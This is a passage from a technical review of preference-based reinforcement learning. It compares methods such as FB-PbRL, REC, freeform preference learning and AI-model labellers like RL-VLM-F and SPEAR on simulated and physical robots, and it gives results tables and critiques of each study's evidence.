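1. **Learn where actions lead.** Two networks learn from the recordings without any reward. The backward network turns a state $s'$ into a vector $B(s')$ of 50 or 100 numbers. The forward network produces a vector $F(s,a,z)$ of the same length, where $z$ stands for a task. Training makes $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$ estimate how much discounted time the agent will spend in $s'$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy for task $z$.

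2. **Learn a policy for every task vector.** An action's value is the time spent in each future state multiplied by that state's reward, added over all states. If $z$ is the average of $B(s')\,r(s')$ over the recordings, this sum becomes $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. For example, if $z=(0.6,\,0.8)$, an action with $F=(50,\,10)$ is worth 38 and one with $F=(30,\,40)$ is worth 50. A policy network learns to choose high-value actions for many sampled values of $z$.

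3. **Find the task vector from the labels.** With the networks fixed, the method averages $B$ over each labelled segment to get $b^+$ for the preferred one and $b^-$ for the other. It then looks for the $z$ that minimises the average of
$$-\log\frac{e^{z^\top b^+}}{e^{z^\top b^+}+e^{z^\top b^-}}$$
over the labels.

4. **Fine-tune.** The method updates $z$, both networks and the policy together, so that $B$ separates preferred from rejected segments more clearly and the policy specialises in the chosen task.

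The loss in the third step is convex in $z$, so gradient descent could not get stuck in a poor local minimum if $z$ were free to have any length. The algorithm rescales $z$ after each update, so this guarantee does not strictly apply. Yang and colleagues describe the method as free of a reward model, but $z^\top B(s)$ is a reward for each state, and the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with averages instead of sums. The practical difference from an ordinary reward model is that the labels have to determine only 50 or 100 numbers, instead of all the weights of a neural network.

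The FB-PbRL experiments used DeepMind Control Suite tasks to avoid the survival instinct in D4RL. The data came from an exploration algorithm that seeks unfamiliar states without being given a task, and it covered five million steps per body. A scripted teacher made 2,000 comparisons of 200-step segments. OPRL, the method of Shin and colleagues, chooses queries based on disagreement between reward models. Each figure is the average return over four tasks.

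| Body | DPPO | LiRE | OPRL | FB-PbRL, steps 1–3 | FB-PbRL, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 202 | 313 | 276 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 242 | 233 | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 309 | 379 | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point in a maze | 16 | 102 | 338 | 69 | 571 |

With all four steps, FB-PbRL scored above 900 out of 1,000 on seven of the 16 tasks. However, LiRE and OPRL trained their policies with IQL, and Yang and colleagues do not report how IQL performs on these recordings with the true reward. The low scores of LiRE and OPRL might therefore reflect IQL's difficulty with aimless data as much as poor reward learning. A variant of FB-PbRL in which an ordinary reward model supplied the preferences during fine-tuning scored 537 on Cheetah, 601 on Walker and 714 on Quadruped. It kept most of FB-PbRL's advantage over the older methods on Cheetah and Walker.

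### Proxy and true rewards on Walker

To show the weakness of ordinary reward models, the team fitted one to the labels for two Walker tasks, running and flipping. They used its output to compute $z$ for the pre-trained networks, without fine-tuning, and compared the result with a $z$ computed from the true reward. The learned rewards clustered in the middle of the range, and the resulting policies had much lower returns. The learned reward must also have misjudged the relative value of states, because uniform compression alone would do little harm when the method rescales $z$.

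Without fine-tuning, FB-PbRL, which finds $z$ directly from the labels, scored 283 on running and 459 on flipping. These scores were still below the 444 and 690 that forward–backward representations reached in the main tests with true rewards for 10,000 steps. Fine-tuning raised FB-PbRL's scores to 504 and 606.

In another comparison, FB-PbRL's 2,000 labels covered only 10,000 recorded steps, in 25-step segments. It averaged 699 on Walker and 826 on Quadruped. The original forward–backward method, given true rewards for the same number of steps, averaged 720 and 562. Only FB-PbRL received a million further training steps for each task, so these results don't show that comparisons are more informative than rewards.

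On Quadruped, cutting the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered FB-PbRL's performance by only about 10%. FB-PbRL also outperformed the older methods when the experimenters corrupted 20% of the labels, though this test was milder than flipping 20% of them because some corrupted labels became ties. When the error rate approached 50%, its performance dropped and its advantage over DPPO shrank. With the contradictory human labels for the pen, FB-PbRL scored 70.2 and 89.0, compared with 76.3 and 75.1 for DPPO. FB-PbRL used an extra imitation term on that task, so the demonstrations may also account for much of its scores.

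### What pre-training needs from the recordings

With pre-training, the network no longer has to learn from the labels which features of a state matter or how to reach the states that the teacher likes. One pre-trained model also serves every task for the same body. Even so, FB-PbRL needed more computing time than OPRL, taking 68.5 hours for the four Walker tasks together compared with 44.

The method assumes that the desired reward is close to a weighted sum of the features in $B$. It also needs labelled segments that differ along every feature the task depends on, because comparisons cannot separate touching a handle from pulling it if the two always occur together. The theoretical bound on the method's error therefore grows as the labelled segments vary less along the least-covered direction.

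Above all, the recordings have to include the states that matter for the task. In the point-robot maze, most of the recorded steps lie near the start in the top left, and few are in the bottom right. FB-PbRL scored 927 when the goal was in the top-left room and 6 when it was in the bottom-right one. Even with true rewards, the original forward–backward method scored only 236 on the bottom-right goal, and that was the best result among the five methods that used true rewards. Yang and colleagues also checked how well a weighted sum of the features reproduces each true reward, and the bottom-right goal had the smallest error of all 16 tasks. But nearly every recorded step earns almost nothing for that goal, so a model that always predicts zero would also have a tiny error.

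Collecting new experience might fix this problem, but adding more labels to the same recordings would not. A preliminary version of FB-PbRL that collects its own data achieved an average return of 665 on the Quadruped tasks, compared with 284 for PrefPPO. This version was not tested on the maze.

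## Physical robots and labels given by AI models

Collecting new experience takes more time and labor on a real robot than in a simulator. At one action per second, a robot arm would need more than eleven days to collect the million steps that simulated arm experiments often use, and someone would have to put the objects back after every attempt. In most work on physical robots, researchers therefore train in simulation first, or start from demonstrations or a large pre-trained policy.

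### Arm movements that look the same

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, reduced the number of human answers by training the reward model on related tasks first. They used ten Meta-World tasks in 25 variations each, with 6,000 scripted comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in total. Their method looks for starting weights $\psi$ from which one gradient step already fits any of these tasks well:

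$$\min_\psi\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla_\psi\mathcal{L}(\psi,\mathcal{D}_i),\,\mathcal{D}_i\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_i$ contains the labels for task $i$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual preference loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. Whenever labels for a new task arrive, the algorithm returns to the starting weights and adapts them to all the labels so far. On six new tasks with scripted labels, it needed 200 to 2,500 labels, a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest label budgets. It matched SAC trained on the true reward on every task except pressing a button.

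One user, who knew the benchmarks well, then replaced the scripted teacher and gave 64 answers per policy on closing a window and 100 on closing a door. The user taught four policies in parallel, two with each method, which took about 45 minutes for the window and an hour for the door. PEBBLE failed completely on the window task but made some progress on the door task, where a robot can succeed by slamming its arm into the door.

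Part of the trouble was that both methods chose pairs of clips on which their reward networks disagreed, and these clips often looked identical to a person. Late in training on the window task, PEBBLE's queries still compared two arm positions that were hard to tell apart, while the pre-trained method's queries compared a closed window with an open one. Hejna and Sadigh let the user skip queries and chose half of the queries at random, but close pairs remained a problem. When four people taught a simulated arm to reach a target, with 48 answers per policy, results got worse once a person's answers matched the true reward less than 75% of the time.

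The experiments on a physical Franka arm used no human labels. Hejna and Sadigh trained the policies in simulation with 200 scripted labels for reaching and 2,000 for pushing a block, then transferred them to the arm. When reaching, the arm stopped 5.6 to 6.1 cm from the target on average, compared with 10.5 to 12.9 cm for PEBBLE. When pushing, it left the block an average of 5.6 cm from one target and 18.8 cm from another, compared with 17.3 and 28.0 cm for PEBBLE. These results are clearly better than PEBBLE's, but all four averages exceed the researchers' thresholds for success, which were 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

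### Acrobatic flight

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, taught a quadrotor to fly powerloops, which are large vertical loops. They started from Preference PPO, the PPO version of the 2017 algorithm, and changed the way it fits the reward. Their method, REC, treats disagreement among several reward networks as uncertainty. If the networks' predictions for step $t$ have mean $m_t$ and standard deviation $s_t$, the predicted preference is

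$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\Phi\left(\frac{\sum_t m^1_t-\sum_t m^2_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s^1_t)^2+\sum_t (s^2_t)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the summed means are 3 and 2. If each sum has a standard deviation of 1, the first clip wins with probability 76%, and if each has a standard deviation of 3, with probability 59%. The networks could make any gap look certain by agreeing exactly, so a second loss term keeps their average disagreement near a target.

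The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent. This is doubtful, because a network that overrates speed will do so throughout a clip. If the error at each step has a standard deviation of 0.1, the total error over 50 steps has a standard deviation of 0.7 when the errors are independent and 5 when they are identical.

REC also adds a random bonus to the agent's reward where the networks disagree, and it resets the network that predicts the newest labels worst. On Walker walk with 1,000 scripted labels, Preference PPO reached a return of 719. The new loss raised the return to 778, adding the bonus raised it to 829, and adding resets lowered it to 815. PPO with the true reward reached 931. On the simulated quadrotor, again with 1,000 scripted labels, REC reached 88.4% of the return of PPO trained on a hand-made reward, compared with 55.2% for Preference PPO.

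The policies then flew a real 220-gram quadrotor without further training, performing continuous powerloops and a vertical figure eight. In the first version of the study, *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, one person also labelled 1,000 pairs, and the team flew the resulting powerloop policy on the real drone.

The 88.4% score is based on the hand-made reward, which agreed with human judgement on only 60.7% of comparisons. This score is good evidence that REC can recover a known reward, but a policy that people think flies better could still score lower.

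### Asking what is better about a run

People may also give inconsistent answers because "better" means several things at once. When a robot puts toast on a plate, one run may use the spatula but drop the toast, while another delivers the toast but touches it with the gripper. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) let people compare two runs separately on criteria such as speed, hygiene and quality of plating. On some tasks, including the toast task, people wrote the criteria themselves. For 295 pairs of toast runs, they gave 1,477 answers, using 41 different names for the criteria.

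A single reward model takes the name of a criterion as text and scores a whole run on that criterion. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, applied to each criterion in turn. The policy is a version of $\pi_{0.5}$, a large pre-trained model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded runs, good and bad, with each run's scores written into the instruction. At test time, the user asks for high scores.

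The table gives success rates in per cent on a physical Franka arm, with 20 trials per method and task. Each task used 239 to 325 compared pairs and 128 to 400 runs by the robot. The single-preference methods use only labels of which run is better overall. One used as many pairs as Freeform Preference Learning (FPL), and the other used 800 to 1,625.

| Task | Imitation | Imitation plus successful runs | Single preference, same pairs | Single preference, more pairs | FPL |
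|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 68 | 65 | 64 | 77 | 94 |
| Plating toast | 15 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| Folding shorts | 10 | 25 | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| Cube into a chosen bowl | 33 | 29 | 43 | 19 | 81 |
| Average | 31 | 37 | 33 | 34 | 75 |

The cube task favours FPL because it tests whether a user can direct one policy to any of three bowls. On the other tasks, FPL still averages 73%, compared with 40% for the best alternative.

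Each overall preference took people about 1.85 times as long to give as each FPL label, because with FPL they watched each pair once and answered several questions about it. Five FPL answers about one pair therefore took about 2.7 times as long as one overall answer. Although collecting 1,492 overall preferences for the toast task should have taken nearly twice as long as collecting FPL's labels, the policy trained on these vaguer judgements succeeded in only 10% of trials.

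However, separate criteria may not explain the whole gain. In a simulated task of putting two objects away in order, FPL succeeded in 84% of runs and the single-preference methods in 73% and 79%, a difference within the margin of error. When Torne and colleagues averaged FPL's scores and used them to weight imitation, success fell to 18%. On that task, how the policy used the reward affected success far more than the number of criteria did.

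### The same hour spent on demonstrations

Three of the four real tasks in that study began with 100 to 148 demonstrations, so the labels added to imitation rather than replacing it. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) also began with imitation, training a policy on 50 to 200 demonstrations of peeling. One expert then gave each peel an overall score from 0 to 9 and judged its thickness twice per second, so these labels were ratings rather than comparisons. A small network learned to correct the first policy's actions, giving more weight to highly rated moments.

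The success rate for peeling rose from 60% to 100% on apples and from 80% to 100% on potatoes. With five trials per condition, these differences could be due to chance, although the average quality score for apples also rose from 3.8 to 7.1. Training a new policy on the same data with the same ratings never succeeded, and the ratings helped only when they were used to make small corrections to a policy that could already peel.

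One demonstration of peeling a cucumber took about 46 seconds, so in an hour a person could record about 78, ignoring the time to change cucumbers, or answer 720 to 1,200 comparisons at the 2017 contractors' pace. Demonstrations are probably the better use of the first hour, because comparisons are of little use until some of the robot's attempts are better than others. Comparisons may become more useful later, if the robot makes mistakes that no demonstration covers or the person can recognise a better peel but not produce one.

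There is no direct comparison of labels and demonstrations at equal human time. Torne and colleagues did not test whether more demonstrations would have helped as much as the labels. Hejna and Sadigh compared 200 preferences with 200 examples of successful states on a running task, and preferences worked better even when the examples came from an expert policy. But their reward model had already been trained on 400,000 scripted comparisons at other running speeds, while the competing method had no such pretraining.

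A person can also correct the robot by taking over during a run. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) uses these takeovers to refine large pre-trained policies. It avoids comparing whole runs because pairs that start under the same conditions are impractical to collect on a real robot. A takeover also shows the robot what it should have done, which a comparison does not. PACT's results on real tasks suggest that takeovers can work well, though PACT also received a reward for success. However, the person has to watch the robot continuously and be able to control it.

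### Replacing the person with an AI model

An AI model could answer the queries instead. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) introduced a method that sends pairs of camera images and a sentence describing the goal to a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text. The model first describes how well each image meets the goal. Given a second prompt, it then uses this description to label the first image, the second or neither as better. The method discards the "neither" labels and otherwise trains much as PEBBLE does.

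Policies trained on these labels matched or beat those trained on scripted labels on six of seven simulated tasks and did worse on the seventh, folding cloth. They did better on Sweep Into, perhaps because the benchmark's reward also gives credit for grasping the cube, which the task does not require. On the Meta-World tasks, the researchers made the robot transparent to focus the model on the object. This is easy in a simulator but requires image editing with a real camera.

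Comparisons also worked better than asking the AI model for a score between 0 and 1. For opening a drawer, most scores were probably zero, and the reward model learned to predict zero everywhere. However, *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that absolute ratings can be more effective than comparisons, including on a real robot, so it is still unclear which to ask for.

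Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *PrefCLM*, used language models without images. Ten copies of GPT-4o each wrote a program that scores a clip from its recorded states and actions, and the method combined the ten scores into one label. Once the programs exist, labels take almost no effort to produce. On most tasks, policies trained with 600 to 5,000 labels per task performed nearly as well as those trained by scripted teachers. They did less well on Quadruped and on opening a drawer unless an expert's answers on 15 pairs helped to select the programs.

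PrefCLM was also tested on a robot arm that brings a spoon to a person's mouth. Ten participants described in words what they wanted, such as a more curved path, and the language models rewrote their own programs in response. Participants were more satisfied with the resulting policy than with the original, which suggests that a few sentences can sometimes replace many comparisons.

### How accurate the labels are

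AI models, like people, have difficulty comparing similar clips. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked five open vision-language models to compare two frames from a demonstration and varied the number of frames between them. The prompt encouraged the models to give no answer when unsure. The table averages the results over up to four Meta-World tasks.

| Frames apart | No answer | Correct when answered |
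|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

Of 100 queries about the closest frames, roughly 76 would get no answer, 15 a correct one and 9 a wrong one. The test contained only frames from demonstrations, and the failed attempts an agent produces during training may be harder to judge. But none of the five models had more than 78 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better.

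The models also made errors unrelated to similarity. With the original RL-VLM-F prompt, they tended to favour whichever clip came second and confused details of one image with the other. Having them describe each clip separately before comparing the two largely removed both errors. According to *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), language models given lists of numbers can report events that did not happen, especially in fine spatial interactions, while vision-language models given still images miss timing. PRIMT queries both kinds of model several times with the clips in different orders. If they disagree, it gives more weight to the vision-language model when the clips look different and to the language model when their motion differs.

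Training a model specifically to judge robots also helps. *Robometer* (2026) reports 27.0% higher accuracy than RL-VLM-F's prompt with GPT-5-mini on pairs of runs of different quality, partly because its model processes whole videos instead of the last frame. But in the study by Luo and colleagues, the same reward model gave opening the wrong drawer almost the same score as opening the right one, so a model with high average accuracy can still make a particular mistake nearly every time.

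### Cheap labels and repeated mistakes

More labels will not correct a mistake of that kind, such as failing to detect whether the gripper is touching the handle. Using more models helps only if their errors differ. PrefCLM improved as the number of language models rose from one to ten, but hardly at all from ten to twenty.

SPEAR avoids many of the errors by skipping pairs that the model probably cannot label. A small network predicts whether the model will give an answer, and SPEAR scores each pair by multiplying this probability by the expected information from the answer. Wu and colleagues tested the rule on opening a drawer, with a simulated teacher that copied the average error rates of the five models. The success rate was 14% with random queries, 21% when queries were chosen by uncertainty, 70% when they were chosen by the probability of an answer, and 81% with the combined rule.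 Uncertainty sampling had been among the best rules with a scripted teacher on Quadruped, but that teacher could always detect the difference within a pair.

A reward model trained without close pairs never learns fine distinctions. This may not matter for opening a drawer, where pulling further is better, but it would matter for peeling, where a slightly thicker cut is worse, and for a planner that has to choose among similar plans.

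On six simulated Meta-World tasks, SPEAR succeeded in 88.9% of runs, compared with 65.1% for RL-VLM-F and 51.4% for PEBBLE with scripted labels. The gap between SPEAR and PEBBLE does not show that AI labels are better than correct ones. This version of PEBBLE was probably poorly suited to the set-up, since it opened the window in only 5.3% of runs but matched SAC on that task in its original tests. SPEAR also starts with a reward program written by an AI model and mixes in random actions to explore. In a separate test, removing both cut its success rate from 88% to 25%. None of these comparisons includes policies trained on human labels, so we don't know how much a person would have improved on the AI teacher.

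Another precaution is to limit the effect of wrong labels. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps the task's own reward for success and uses AI labels only to learn a score $\Phi(s)$ for each state. The agent receives a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Like the reward differences that EPIC removes, this bonus cannot change which policy is best. With poor labels from small models, returns did not fall below those from the success reward alone, whereas RL-VLM-F's did. But the method needs a reliable signal of success, and PbRL is often meant for tasks that lack one.

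AI labels save human effort but not necessarily time. In the drawer experiment, each query took about 30 seconds, six to ten times as long as the human contractors took in 2017. SPEAR reached 30% success after 960 queries and 9.1 hours, while RL-VLM-F needed 1,640 queries and 13.6 hours to reach the same rate.

Wu and colleagues also ran SPEAR from scratch on one arm of a physical Mobile ALOHA robot. Training converged after 720 AI comparisons for opening a drawer, 660 for opening a window and 500 for pushing a ball, but they give no success rates. At about one second per step, with five-second pauses between attempts, learning to open the drawer took about 5.6 hours of robot time. A person could have answered the 720 queries in an hour or less. Someone still had to reset the drawer by hand after each of about 364 attempts, so using AI labels saved only the smaller part of the human work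 on this robot.
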